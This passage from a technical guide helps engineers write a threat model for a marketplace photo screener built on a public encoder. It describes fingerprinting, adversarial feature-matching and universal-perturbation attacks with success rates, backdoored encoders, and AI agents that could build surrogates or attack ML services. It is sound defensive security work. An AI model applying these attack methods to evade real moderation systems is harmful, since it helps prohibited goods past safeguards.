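Lineage recovery is the task of working out which model was derived from which, not only whether two models are related. It could help a seller who has found a well-known encoder but suspects that the marketplace started from a fine-tuned copy.

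*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) infers which language models were fine-tuned from which, without access to their weights. The method needs the probability each model assigns to every token of a text the tester supplies, and a service that returns only text doesn't reveal these probabilities. It relies on a fine-tuned model inheriting some of its parent's close fit to the parent's training examples. On a benchmark of 25 family trees, one version of the method recovered the trees better than the other methods compared.

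The method in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) needs the full weights of every model. The seller could use it to sort the public relatives of a candidate encoder, but he couldn't place the screener among them without its weights. Even the sorting may be unreliable. *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025) tested the method on image models and found that it failed when the descendants differed only in length of fine-tuning.

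### Deciding which level to grant

The marketplace's engineers already know which base model their system uses, but they should still run fingerprinting on it to find out how easily someone else could identify the base model.

1. **Search for public clues.** The engineers should look through the company's documentation, licence notices, job adverts and apps, and note anything that names the base model or suggests how much of it they retrained.
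2. **Build a pool as an outsider would**, using hub rankings and popular tutorials, and record whether it includes the real base model. If it doesn't, they should add it before testing, along with any close relatives.
3. **Fingerprint the screener through its normal interface.** It returns only the top label, so they should use Chen and colleagues' method, with pairs for several depths. They should record how many queries it took and how many uploads the screener blocked.
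4. **Remove the real base model and repeat.** If the method now confidently names another model, a correct answer in the previous step is weaker evidence that an outsider could identify the right one.

They can then choose the level from the strongest evidence they found.

| Finding | Knowledge to grant the attacker |
|---|---|
| The base model is public, but no clue names it and fingerprinting fails | A pool of candidates that includes it |
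| A public clue names it, or fingerprinting identifies it | The exact base model |
| The attacker can also learn or estimate K | The exact base model and the frozen layers |
| The team deployed a public model unchanged, or the whole classifier is in an app | The full deployed weights |

A failed fingerprinting attempt shouldn't lower the assumed level of attacker knowledge if a public clue already names the base model. It also doesn't show that the model will stay hidden, because a former employee could reveal it or someone could develop a better method. For example, Wang and colleagues needed class scores to identify the base model in 2018, but Chen and colleagues needed only labels in 2021. If the team relies on a defence that hides the link to the base model, it should repeat the fingerprinting with that defence in place.

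The record should include the date, the candidates and the number of queries, so that the engineers can tell when it is out of date. They should repeat the test whenever they retrain the screener or change what it returns. For example, if the marketplace began to show sellers a confidence score for each class, sellers could use Wang and colleagues' method too.

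## Writing the scope of the threat model

The marketplace's engineers can learn from fingerprinting and public clues how much a seller could find out about their encoder. They still have to decide what the seller wants, what else he can do, and which attacks to leave out. The scope records those decisions in writing. Without it, two teams could test the same screener and report very different adversarial accuracies, and a reader couldn't tell whether either had made a mistake.

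In the slides *Meta concerns in ML security/privacy*, Asokan says an attacker model should state the attacker's goals, how the attacker's data compares with the target's training data, what access the attacker has to the target model, how often they may interact with it, and whether they adapt. The goal should come first because it determines what counts as a successful attack.

### The goal

The seller needs a targeted attack that gets the picture labeled as ordinary goods. Most published threat models for this setting use a looser criterion. TAPM, the transfer attack with public models, counts any wrong label as a success. If the engineers used that criterion, they would overstate the damage, because the marketplace would still block many of the pictures counted as successes.

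Suya and colleagues point out that untargeted attacks, which have a looser criterion for success, often succeed nearly every time on ordinary models, so an evaluator can't tell a strong attack from a mediocre one.

The scope should name the attacker as well as the goal. The engineers should plan for a dealer who lists prohibited medicines every week rather than a person with one knife to sell, because the dealer can spread the cost of an attack over hundreds of sales, while the person with the knife will give up quickly.

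### Knowledge and access

Suya and colleagues sort black-box attacks along four axes. Two describe the attacker's access to the target and two describe his data.

| Axis | Possible settings | Photo screener |
|---|---|---|
| Query access | No queries before the final input, or interactive queries | Interactive, but blocked uploads put the account at risk |
| Detail of the answer | Top label only, scores for the top k classes, or scores for all classes | Top label only |
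| Quality of the attacker's data | No, partial or complete overlap with the target's training data | Partial |
| Quantity of the attacker's data | Too little to train a useful model, or enough | Enough |

Overlap here means similarity between the sources of the data, in pictures or labels. New photographs from the same source count as complete overlap, even if the attacker has none of the original files. The seller has partial overlap because he can copy thousands of accepted listings, which resemble the screener's training pictures of ordinary goods, but he has to find pictures of prohibited goods elsewhere.

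The axes produce 24 combinations, since the detail of the answer matters only when the attacker can query. When Suya and colleagues placed the published attacks in this grid in 2023, half the cells were empty, including the screener's. They found no attacks for someone with plenty of data that only partly overlaps with the target's, although they call this perhaps the most relevant case in practice. An empty cell isn't evidence of safety, because it may only mean that researchers hadn't tried.

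Pretrained models don't fit neatly on any of the four axes, so Suya and colleagues add them as a fifth. Researchers used to build surrogates directly from the target model, and a surrogate's quality depended largely on the attacker's data. Public models changed this, because an attacker with no photographs can download a model that another company trained on private data very similar to the target's. He benefits from that similarity without seeing the data. Suya and colleagues record such an attacker as having no data of his own, and they rate data quality by the public model's training data.

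The seller could therefore have a high-quality surrogate before he has collected any pictures. A scope that lists only the attacker's data would omit this possibility.

Their grid still doesn't record whether the target was built from the public model, so the engineers should add a line for this, including the level of knowledge they chose after fingerprinting and the number of frozen layers, K. The threat model in *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) suggests another line for the encoder's training data. The encoder's developer has both the encoder and that data, but an outsider may have only the encoder and would then have to prepare the attack with unrelated images.

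The same threat model also lists what the defender controls. A downstream team doesn't control how the developer trained the encoder, but it decides how to fine-tune the encoder and process the data. This list is worth copying into the scope because it shows readers which defences the team could adopt.

### Resources and permitted changes

Researchers often limit the number of iterations, or rounds of adjusting the picture, in an attack. Suya and colleagues object that attackers care about time and money instead. In their tests of targeted attacks, one method succeeded less than 20% of the time with the usual 40 iterations, but nearly 80% of the time when it ran longer. An attacker can leave a computer running overnight. The scope should therefore set limits in hours, money and labelled photographs.

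The perturbation budget also strongly affects the result. Suya and colleagues report that almost all attacks on standard models succeed nearly 100% of the time when the budget is large enough, but that success can fall below 60% when they halve it to 8/255. If the engineers tested only at 8/255, they might conclude that the screener was fairly safe, even though a seller would have no reason to stay within that budget.

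The seller doesn't have to keep his change invisible. The marketplace never sees the original photograph, so it can't compare the two, and mild noise could pass for the effect of a cheap camera. But buyers must still recognise the knife. He could also use an adversarial patch, a visible pattern confined to a small part of the picture. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023) note in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* that patches are easier than faint noise to use on physical objects. The seller could print one and lay it next to the knife.

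The engineers still need a numerical budget to compare their results with published ones. They should describe it as a measuring tool and add a second test that uses the seller's real constraint.

### TAPM and the downstream-agnostic model

A team can save work by adopting a published threat model, provided it fits. TAPM gives the attacker three capabilities:

1. He has white-box access to every publicly available model trained for the same task, and can use any of them as a surrogate.
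2. He can't train or fine-tune a neural network.
3. He can submit one or more adversarial inputs to the target, but can't run a query-based attack.

The attacker doesn't know the target's weights or training set. An attack in TAPM is a pair (S, A), where S is a public model and A is a known attack algorithm. It succeeds if the target gives any wrong label to an image altered within the perturbation budget. Sitawarin and colleagues assume that the attacker picks the best available pair. With 24 public models and 11 algorithms, there are 264 pairs, and the target's adversarial accuracy is its accuracy against the most damaging pair.

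In a blog post, *Defending Against Transfer Attacks From Public Models* (2023), the same researchers call TAPM weaker than the white-box, query-based, and ordinary transfer threat models, the last of which lets the attacker train a surrogate. They chose TAPM because its attacks need the fewest resources, and they expect such attacks to be the most common, a reasonable prediction that could still be wrong.

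By contrast, the attacker in Zhou and colleagues' downstream-agnostic model has the encoder, which he has bought or downloaded, but knows neither the downstream task nor the encoder's pretraining data. Because he doesn't know which images he will need to alter, he prepares one pattern that should work on all of them. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes an intermediate case. The attacker has both the base model and the images he wants to alter, so he can prepare a separate change for each image.

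| | TAPM | Downstream-agnostic | Downstream transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed by | Sitawarin and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues |
| Surrogate | Public models for the same task | The target's own encoder | The target's own base model |
| Knowledge of the task | Knows it | None | Has the pictures, but not the fine-tuned model |
| Training a network | Forbidden | Allowed, to generate the pattern | Not needed |
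| Use of the target | Receives finished pictures | Receives finished pictures | Receives finished pictures |
| Change to the picture | Limited noise, made for each picture | One noise pattern or patch for all pictures | Limited noise, made for each picture |
| Success | Any wrong label | Any changed label | Any wrong label |

None of the three describes the seller. He knows the task because the marketplace publishes its list of prohibited goods. He has his own photograph, may have the encoder, and needs the classifier to return one particular label.

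Lei and colleagues come closer on the last point. They keep the downstream-agnostic assumptions but make the attack targeted, by choosing a "threat image" and altering other pictures until the encoder gives them features similar to those of the threat image. The attack succeeds if the classifier gives the altered picture the same label as the threat image. A seller could use the picture from any accepted listing as the threat image, since its acceptance shows that the screener labels it as ordinary goods.

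The seller can combine the encoder from one of these threat models with the knowledge of the task from another. The engineers should therefore write a scope that includes everything he can plausibly do at the same time, rather than choose a single threat model.

### Whether the ban on training holds

Sitawarin and colleagues give two possible reasons for forbidding training. A suitable training set might not be publicly available, or training might take more expertise and resources than the attack is worth.

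The second reason was already weak for a system like the screener. A linear head is tiny, and free tutorials explain how to train one. An attacker may not need to train one at all, because the 24 public models in TAPM's experiments include CLIP, which can score how well a picture matches a written description. A seller could give CLIP the names of the ten classes and have a classifier for the screener's task without training anything.

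AI agents have weakened the argument from expertise further. MLE-Bench tests them on 75 machine-learning competitions, including image tasks, and awards medals by comparing their scores with those of the original human competitors. According to *MLEvolve* (2026), an experienced engineer could solve 22 of the tasks in under two hours each, 38 would take two to ten hours, and the other 15 would take longer. *ScienceFlow* (2026), from a team at Huawei, reports medals on 70.22% of the tasks within 24 hours. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports 70.7% within 24 hours and 76.0% within 48. Both results come from the agents' developers, but the 24-hour figures are close, and training a small head is much easier than most of these tasks.

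The strongest evidence for doubting agents concerns a different kind of work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model credits for each. The papers' original authors rejected both results. The agents dropped good ideas after weak experiments and didn't rethink their approach when reviews were negative.

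The agents did complete all the engineering, including debugging rented graphics processors and running hundreds of experiments. The researchers stepped in to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Each agent spent less than half its credits. Two papers are too few to show how often agents fail at research, but an attacker who wants a surrogate needs an accurate classifier rather than original research, and an agent can measure accuracy for itself.

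Agents may also help with the attack. *AttackPilot* (2025) describes an agent that attacks machine-learning services to extract private information, and an early trial suggested that the agent could be extended to adversarial examples.

A scope should therefore no longer assume that attackers lack the skill to train a model. The cost of training can still be a reason to exclude it, but a weaker one when the attacker is a medicine dealer than when they are selling a single knife.

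The argument from data is harder to dismiss. MLE-Bench supplies the datasets, so a high score doesn't show that an agent could collect labelled pictures of prohibited goods. A team that classifies a rare kind of malware might keep the ban for this reason. Sitawarin and colleagues accept that the argument isn't absolute, since a well-financed attacker could assemble a training set and have it labelled by paid workers or by the target itself. The engineers can replace the ban with a data limit, such as the 2,000 photographs in their adequacy test, and let the attacker train any model on them.

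### Whether the ban on queries holds

TAPM rules out query-based attacks on one of two grounds. Either the defender catches the attacker as soon as an attempt fails, as might happen with a login system, or the system has other effective defences against queries. The defences Sitawarin and colleagues list are returning only the top label, limiting the rate of queries and watching for suspicious patterns.

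The paper's results depend heavily on the ban. An attack with 1,000 queries and access to scores cut the accuracy of the paper's own defended model from 96.1% to 8.8%, and accuracy recovered only with the addition of a separate defence against queries.

The screener doesn't meet the first condition. Honest sellers sometimes upload kitchen knives by mistake, so the marketplace can't close an account after one blocked picture. The marketplace does hide the screener's scores, which helps. Suya and colleagues report that the best attack using only labels succeeded 20% of the time within 10,000 queries, while attacks that used all the scores succeeded almost every time.

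But a public model can reduce the number of queries an attacker needs. In another of their experiments, an attack that started from scratch needed 2,317 queries on average, but only 117 when they first prepared the pictures on four surrogates and used queries just for those that failed. A limit of 500 queries is far below the first average but well above the second. The target in this experiment returned all its scores, so the screener's attacker would probably need more queries, but the engineers still shouldn't base their limit only on attackers without surrogates.

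A scope can rely on monitoring only if the monitoring is already in place and someone reads the logs. The engineers should ask whether the marketplace counts blocked uploads, detects near-copies of the same picture and can link several accounts to one person.

They can then test the answers by asking a colleague to upload slightly different versions of a blocked picture from several accounts until the marketplace stops him. The number of uploads blocked before then is a good starting point for the attacker's query budget. If nothing stops him, query-based attacks belong in the scope.

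Counting blocked uploads makes sense because label-only attacks usually cause them. The attacker starts with a picture that already gets the label he wants, such as one of a teapot, and gradually makes it more like the picture of the knife. Whenever it gets too close to the knife, the screener blocks the upload.

### How much secrecy to assume

TAPM also assumes that the target's weights stay secret. Researchers disagree about whether a threat model should rely on this.

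Sitawarin and colleagues count Gilmer and colleagues (2018) and Apruzzese and colleagues (2023) among those who consider the usual academic threat models unrealistic. Part of their own argument is that training a model to withstand an attacker who knows everything usually makes it less accurate on ordinary pictures. On ImageNet, the best such model they compared was 63.0% accurate without any attack, against 80.4% for an undefended model. A marketplace that accepted such a loss would mislabel many honest listings to stop an attacker who might not exist. According to Suya and colleagues, Apruzzese and colleagues studied real attacks and found that attackers prefer effective methods that take little effort and can be automated, and that the relevant measure is the total effort.

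Others hold that security shouldn't depend on secrecy. The classic version is Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Asokan refers to it when he criticises the phrase "adaptive adversaries", presumably because a serious attacker should be expected to know the defence. Weights can also leak, and Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who has their defended model's weights can reduce its accuracy to 0%.

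The disagreement depends partly on what serves as the key. A good key is hard to guess and easy to replace, but the screener's head is neither. A seller with the same encoder can train a similar head on a hundred photographs, and if the original head leaked, a replacement trained on the same data would probably behave almost identically. Sitawarin and colleagues write in their blog post that keeping a model secret stops white-box attacks, but secrecy would hide only the head of the screener.

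The critics' own standard also counts against relying on the encoder's secrecy, because an attacker can download it with almost no effort. The critics have a stronger case for treating the head's exact weights and the private training photographs as secret, since a typical seller can't easily obtain them. The engineers can judge the screener mainly by how well it resists an attacker who has the encoder but not the head, and report a full white-box test separately as the worst case.

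Attackers also have easy options that don't involve adversarial examples. A seller could photograph the knife in a closed box and explain in a private message what is inside. No improvement to the classifier would stop him, so the scope should list such tricks along with the other controls that deal with them.

### Attackers who publish the base model

Everything so far assumes that the attacker only reads the public weights. He might instead publish an encoder he has tampered with and wait for teams to download it. For example, he could plant a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when a picture contains a trigger he has chosen.

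This attacker needs a separate threat model because he acts before the marketplace has trained anything, while the seller acts after the screener is running. He also doesn't have to search for a weakness, because he has created one. The perturbation budget doesn't limit him in the same way either, since he can choose an innocent-looking trigger, such as a particular mug next to the knife.

The tests differ too, because the engineers could run every attack in their scope on a tampered encoder, get good results and still miss the trigger. They would need to check who published the file, whether it matches the original release and whether unusual patterns in the input produce strange outputs. If they found a problem, they would replace the encoder instead of training the screener to resist small changes.

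Most research makes the same distinction. Zhou and colleagues separate backdoors and poisoning, which usually happen during training, from adversarial examples, which appear when the model is in use. Suya and colleagues leave poisoned targets out of their taxonomy but warn that an attacker who combines both methods could be extremely potent.

A developer who publishes a clean encoder and later attacks systems built on it belongs with the attackers who only read the public model, because he hasn't changed the file. He knows more than an outsider, since he also has the original training data.

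### Labels from standard taxonomies

An auditor may want references to a standard vocabulary. In NIST's taxonomy, the seller is a gray-box attacker, and any queries he makes are decision-based. The gray-box label is too broad to replace a description of what this attacker has. The engineers can also cite entries from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. They should take the identifiers from the edition current when they sign the scope, and record which edition they used.

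### A scope statement for the photo screener

Suppose the engineers froze the whole encoder and trained a linear head, and one of them named the encoder in a conference talk. In the monitoring trial, the marketplace closed each of the colleague's accounts after five blocked uploads and linked the accounts to him after the fourth, so he had 20 uploads blocked in total. This limit and the others below are invented, but the engineers should be able to defend the reason for each.

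| Decision | What the engineers write |
|---|---|
| System | The ten-class screener behind the upload form, including its resizing and cropping. It returns the top label only. |
| Attacker | A dealer who repeatedly lists prohibited goods. |
| Goal | The screener labels a prohibited item as ordinary goods. Any other wrong label counts as a failed attack. |
| Knowledge of the model | The exact encoder and version, the fact that all its layers are frozen, how the screener resizes pictures, and the ten classes. He doesn't have the head's weights. |
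| Data | All public listings, and up to 2,000 photographs that he labels himself. He doesn't have the screener's training photographs. |
| Surrogates | The encoder, any other public model, and anything he trains on his data. |
| Access | Up to 20 blocked uploads across all his accounts. He may use them to improve his pictures. |
| Resources | $1,000, 48 hours on one graphics card, and an AI agent that can do machine-learning engineering. |
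| Permitted changes | L-infinity budgets of 8/255 and 16/255, tested separately. In a third test, any edit or patch that leaves the item recognisable to nine out of ten people. |
| Defender's control | The head, any fine-tuning, the handling of pictures and the upload limits. The marketplace didn't train the encoder. |

The exclusions need as much care, because a reader will otherwise assume the team forgot them. Each one should have a reason and a condition under which it would no longer apply.

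| Excluded | Why | When to reconsider |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that need more than 20 blocked uploads | The marketplace stopped the colleague at that point | The upload rules change, or a new trial gets further |
| An attacker with the head's weights | The head stays on a private server. The engineers still run this test as a worst case | The screener moves into the phone app, or the weights leak |
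| A tampered encoder | It has its own threat model, with different tests | The team downloads a new encoder or a new version |
| Photographs that hide the item | The picture contains nothing to detect. Text checks and buyers' reports cover these listings | The marketplace drops either control |
| Employees who alter the screener | Internal access controls cover them | An outside contractor gets access |

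The engineers should date the statement and have someone from the moderation team read it before testing starts. Moderators see what sellers try and may know of an easier trick than any in the table.

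## Testing attacks prepared on the same base model

Within this scope, the seller has the screener's exact encoder and knows that the engineers froze all of it. The engineers should therefore start by testing the attack he would prepare on that encoder.

### Matching the features of another picture

The seller has a picture of a knife, x, and chooses a target image t, such as a teapot from an accepted listing. He then looks for a small change δ that brings the encoder's features of the knife as close as possible to those of the teapot:

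minimise ‖f(x + δ) − f(t)‖₂, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

This method is called feature matching. Because the seller has the encoder's weights, he can calculate how each pixel affects the distance. He nudges all the pixels in the direction that reduces the distance, recalculates and repeats. Wang and colleagues ran 2,000 rounds per picture, which took about two minutes on one graphics card. At that speed, one card could process about 1,440 pictures in the 48 hours in the scope.

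If the engineers had frozen only the first K layers, the seller would match the output of layer K instead.

An untargeted attacker can use the same method. Wang and colleagues chose five target images from different classes, altered the picture to match each one, and kept the version that came closest to its target.

### How close the features must be

A small perturbation budget rarely allows an exact match. With a linear head, it is possible to work out how close is close enough.

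Each class j has a score s_j = w_j · f(x) + b_j, where w_j is the head's list of weights for that class. Suppose the screener gives the target image t the label c. The margin over another class j is how far c is ahead:

m_j = s_c(t) − s_j(t)

For the altered picture x′ = x + δ, the lead of c over j is

s_c(x′) − s_j(x′) = m_j + (w_c − w_j) · (f(x′) − f(t))

The constants b_j cancel out. Now suppose the features of x′ and t differ by at most η in L2 distance. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last term can't be lower than −η‖w_c − w_j‖. The altered picture is therefore certain to get label c if

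η‖w_c − w_j‖ < m_j for every other class j

For a head with only two features, where w_c − w_j is (3, −4) and the margin is 2.0, the norm of the difference is √(9 + 16) = 5, so η has to be below 2.0 / 5 = 0.4. A feature error of length 0.4 in the worst direction, (−0.24, 0.32), changes the lead by −0.72 − 1.28 = −2.0, and the two classes tie.

The attacker can tolerate larger errors in other directions. An error of (0.8, 0.6) has a length of 1.0, well over the limit, but changes the lead by 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. The screener's head compares ten classes, so the differences between its weight lists cover at most nine independent directions out of 768. Errors in the other 759 don't affect the label. This helps explain why an attack can still succeed with an imperfect match.

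The seller can't calculate the limit without the head, so the engineers should do it for a sample of accepted listings. For each listing, the limit is the smallest value of m_j / ‖w_c − w_j‖ over the nine other classes. Pictures with the highest limits make the best target images, because the seller can miss them by the most and still succeed. He could find roughly the same pictures by training his own head.

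The result depends on the scale of the features, so a limit of 0.4 for one encoder can't be compared with 0.4 for another. The formula applies only to linear heads. With a deeper head, identical features still guarantee identical labels, but the safe distance is harder to calculate.

### The first systematic test

In 2018, Wang and colleagues published what they believed was the first extensive study of the attack. They built four image classifiers, training each with the method that made it most accurate. For targeted attacks, they drew 1,000 random pairs of source and target images from test photographs that the classifier labelled correctly. For untargeted attacks, they drew 1,000 source images with five target images each.

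| Task | Base model | Frozen layers | Clean accuracy | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | VGG-Face | 15 of 16 | 98.55% | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises | VGG16 | 15 of 16 | 88.27% | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | VGG16 | 10 of 16 | 96.16% | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| Flowers | ResNet50 | None | 95.59% | 1.1% | 37.25% |

The more of the base model the researchers had retrained, the less often the attack succeeded. When they had trained only the head, the attack almost always produced the chosen label. Against the fully fine-tuned flower classifier, the targeted attack did about as well as picking one of the 102 classes at random.

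The table alone can't show how much of the decline came from retraining, because the four classifiers also differ in other ways, including the base model, the number of classes and the budget. The researchers measured the budget in DSSIM, their measure of visible change, and set it for each task at a level they judged unnoticeable. It was 0.003 for faces and flowers and 0.005 for irises, and the paper gives both 0.01 and 0.005 for traffic signs.

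A second experiment gives better evidence because it varied the attacked layer while keeping the classifier the same. For faces, targeted success was above 88.4% when the attacker matched layer 13 or later, but it fell to 1.2% at layer 10 and earlier. To match an early layer, the attacker would have to make a knife's edges look like a teapot's, which a small perturbation can't do. For traffic signs, success peaked at layer 10, the last frozen layer. It fell at earlier layers for the same reason, and at later ones because retraining had changed them from the public copy.

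Freezing fewer layers makes matching harder because the attacker can't rely on the later layers, and the remaining layers are harder to match.

The seller doesn't have to know K in advance. Wang and colleagues suggest starting at the deepest layer, trying a few pictures at each layer, and continuing as long as the success rate rises. These trials would use up some of his 20 blocked uploads, so he would do better to learn K from a tutorial or a conference talk.

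The untargeted attack reached 100% success on irises because the classifier was so sensitive that almost any noise changed its answer. Success stayed near 100% whichever layer the attacker matched. The engineers should check for this sensitivity by adding random noise of the same size to their test pictures. If the noise alone causes many errors, a high untargeted success rate is weak evidence about the shared encoder.

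Retraining more layers can also reduce clean accuracy. When Wang and colleagues cut the face data from 90 photographs per person to 50 and retrained two more layers, clean accuracy dropped to 19.1%. Training only the head on the same data gave 97.69%. A team with few photographs may have to freeze the encoder.

### Why attacking the old labels usually fails

If the base model came with its own classes, a seller might try something simpler, running an ordinary white-box attack on those classes and hoping that the result also fools the screener.

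Wang and colleagues tried this with a leading white-box attack by Carlini and Wagner. They could test only untargeted attacks because the old and new models had different labels. Fewer than 0.3% of the altered pictures fooled the new classifier in any of the four tasks, including the two in which the attacker had every layer except the head.

The attack failed because it targeted the base model's decision boundaries, and the new head's boundaries are in different places. A white-box attack of this kind searches for the smallest change that moves a picture across a boundary between two of the old classes. A picture changed just enough for the base model to label it as a different breed of dog has hardly moved, so a head that separates knives from teapots is unlikely to classify it differently.

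*Smart App Attack* reports a similar result and explains it the same way. On three public models, each with a new head for recognising flowers, the paper's own attack had a success rate at least 133% higher than that of an attack prepared on the pretrained model's decision boundary.

*Data-Free Adversarial Perturbations for Practical Black-Box Attack* (2020), by contrast, argues that an attack on a pretrained model will probably also mislead a model fine-tuned from it, because each output of the fine-tuned model may be roughly a weighted sum of the pretrained model's outputs.

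The two positions are compatible if the size of the change matters. An attack that stops as soon as it crosses an old boundary barely disturbs the features, but one that uses the whole budget may disturb them enough to affect any head. A comparison by Zhou and colleagues supports this. They prepared a classic universal perturbation, a single noise pattern for all pictures, on encoders that still had a head for the original classes, and it changed 42% to 49% of the labels on a new task with frozen encoders. The 0.3% figure is therefore a good reason to prefer attacks on features, but it doesn't justify assuming that every attack on the old labels will fail.

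### Disrupting the features instead of matching them

An attacker who will accept any wrong label doesn't need a target image and can instead push the features away from where they should be. Three groups have developed this idea since 2022, each pushing the features in a different way.

In *Pre-Trained Adversarial Perturbations*, Ban and Dong (2022) looked for one noise pattern δ that, when added to an input x, raises the activations (output values) of the early layers as far as possible. In simplified form, they maximised ‖f_k(x + δ)‖₂ for an early layer k. They added random noise while preparing the pattern to make it work on more models, and tested it on ten downstream tasks. They reported a large improvement over earlier methods.

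Early layers were the hardest to match in the 2018 experiments, but here they are the best place to attack. To match a teapot, the attacker must reproduce its edges while making only small changes to the image. Disrupting a knife is easier because he only has to overactivate the edge detectors, and fine-tuning tends to leave basic features like these intact.

The AdvEncoder attack, by Zhou and colleagues, also uses one pattern for every picture. They train a small network to generate it, with three goals:

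- to push the encoder's features of each altered picture away from those of the original
- to change the picture's high-frequency content, meaning its fine texture and sharp edges
- to keep the pattern faint

The second goal, changing the picture's texture, partly makes up for the lack of labels. Without labels, an attacker can move a picture a long way in feature space and still leave it among pictures of the same class. Neural networks rely heavily on texture, so changing it makes this outcome less likely.

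Zhou and colleagues tested 14 ways of training an encoder without labels, all using ResNet18, a fairly small architecture. They pretrained each encoder on ImageNet or on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and attacked classifiers for four downstream tasks. With an L-infinity budget of 10/255, the pattern succeeded about 76% of the time on average across all settings. A visible patch covering 3% of the picture succeeded over 90% of the time.

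Zheng and colleagues prepare a separate change for each picture. They attack vision transformers, which cut a picture into small squares and represent each square as a list of numbers called a token. In their Downstream Transfer Attack, they try to make the altered picture's tokens point in a different direction from the original's. They measure this by average cosine similarity, which is 1 when the tokens point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The attack has four steps.

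1. Attack the first layer for three rounds. If the average similarity falls below 0.25, stop.
2. Otherwise, start again and attack all the layers from about a third of the way up, together, for 20 rounds.
3. Pick the four layers where the similarity fell furthest.
4. Start again from the original picture and attack only those four.

The search is worthwhile because the weakest layers depend on how the developer pretrained the encoder. Zheng and colleagues compared three pretraining methods on twelve-layer encoders. The weakest layers were the first three for MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures; the seventh to ninth for DINO, which learns by comparing unlabelled pictures; and the last two for AugReg, which learns from labels.

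An attack tied to early layers should therefore do well on MAE and badly on the others. They found this pattern when they tested Ban and Dong's method on the same models at the same budget of 10/255. On fully fine-tuned classifiers, it scored 94.74% with MAE but only 34.39% with AugReg and 23.02% with DINO. If the screener's engineers ran only that attack on a DINO encoder, they could easily conclude that their system was robust.

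None of these attacks lets the seller choose the label, but he may get the one he wants by luck, particularly if he uses the same pattern on every picture. In Zhou and colleagues' plots, the altered pictures gather in one part of the feature space, so a classifier will probably give most of them the same label. If that label is "ordinary goods", the seller has a pattern he can add to every listing, and he needs only one upload to find out. He could prepare ten such patterns and try each one. The engineers should therefore record which label each disrupted picture gets, as well as whether the label changed.

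### Forcing a chosen label

Lei and colleagues returned to feature matching in May 2026. To match the features of their threat image, they train a generator, a network that takes a picture and produces noise tailored to it. Training minimises

2 × ‖f(x_adv) − f(t)‖₂ + ‖x_adv − x‖₂

The first term is the distance that matters in the derivation above, and the second keeps the noise small. Once the attacker has trained the generator, he can alter new pictures almost instantly instead of running a separate search for each.

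The tests covered ten encoders, all built on ResNet18 and pretrained on CIFAR-10. The table shows the average share of altered images that got the same label as the threat image. STL10 and ANIMALS10 are other image datasets with ten classes each.

| Attacker's pictures | CIFAR-10 classifier | STL10 classifier | ANIMALS10 classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100.00% | 93.35% | 60.83% |
| STL10 | 99.31% | 94.79% | 88.63% |
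| ANIMALS10 | 99.43% | 95.43% | 97.74% |

The perfect score comes from the easiest case, in which the encoder's training data, the attacker's images and the downstream task all come from CIFAR-10. This is a weak test of an attack meant to work on unknown tasks. STL10 is also similar, since it shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. On ANIMALS10, the hardest test, the attack's success rate ranged from 21.20% to 98.25% depending on the encoder.

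For the photo screener, though, 60.83% is probably too low. The seller knows what he wants to sell and can photograph it, so he is closer to the bottom right of the table, where the attacker's pictures match the task. He can also skip the generator and optimise each photograph directly. The low figure shows that a generator trained on tiny everyday pictures may not work well on new ones. It does not show whether the encoder can resist attacks.

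The scores also count as successes some pictures that already belonged to the threat image's class. These made up about a tenth of the CIFAR-10 pictures, since the classifier was still right 10.21% of the time when it gave every altered picture the threat image's label. The seller has no reason to disguise ordinary goods, so a test of the screener should include only pictures of prohibited items that it blocks before the attack.

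The perturbation budget is the biggest weakness. Lei and colleagues say they limit the noise to ε and clip it after every training step, but they don't state the value of ε or the norm. They also report that raising the weight on the first term from 2 to 5 produced noticeable noise, and that removing the second term made the pictures visibly different from the originals. Either the clipping worked and the limit must have been loose enough to allow visible changes, so that the second term was mainly responsible for hiding the noise, or the clipping failed and there was no firm limit.

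Their success rates therefore can't be compared with results at 8/255 or 10/255. It is also unclear whether their attack beat earlier ones because it was better or because it made larger changes. The engineers could find out for their own system by running feature matching at the two budgets in the scope and checking the largest pixel change in every finished file.

The small size of the encoders is a less serious objection. The researchers repeated the test on a version of CLIP, a larger model, and the averages ranged from 89.08% to 99.73%. The missing budget affects these figures too, but they suggest that the attack isn't limited to small models trained on small pictures.

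A further experiment replaced the generator, which makes noise for each picture, with one fixed noise pattern for all pictures. Average success at forcing a chosen label fell from nearly 100% to 34.94% on CIFAR-10, 76.08% on STL10 and 9.13% on ANIMALS10.

The second compared ways of measuring the distance between features. Matching by L2 distance worked well on all six encoders tested, with a lowest result of 73.39%. With cosine similarity, results ranged from 0% to 100%. Cosine similarity ignores the magnitude of the feature vector but a linear head doesn't, so two images whose features point in exactly the same direction can still get different scores. Cosine similarity worked well for Zheng and colleagues because they only wanted to move the features away from their original position.

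### Whether full fine-tuning still protects

Zheng and colleagues' results make it hard to rely on fine-tuning the whole model as a defense, even though the 2018 results suggested it could work. They fine-tuned a vision transformer about the size of the screener on ten datasets, using full fine-tuning, LoRA and another adapter method, AdaptFormer. The table shows the average success of their own attack.

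| Pretraining | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | AdaptFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugReg | 96.44% | 95.78% | 95.15% |
| MAE | 94.77% | 95.57% | 94.90% |
| DINO | 88.13% | 94.32% | 95.90% |
| Average | 93.11% | 95.22% | 95.32% |

Full fine-tuning lowered the average success rate by only about two points compared with the adapters. It made a clear difference only with DINO.

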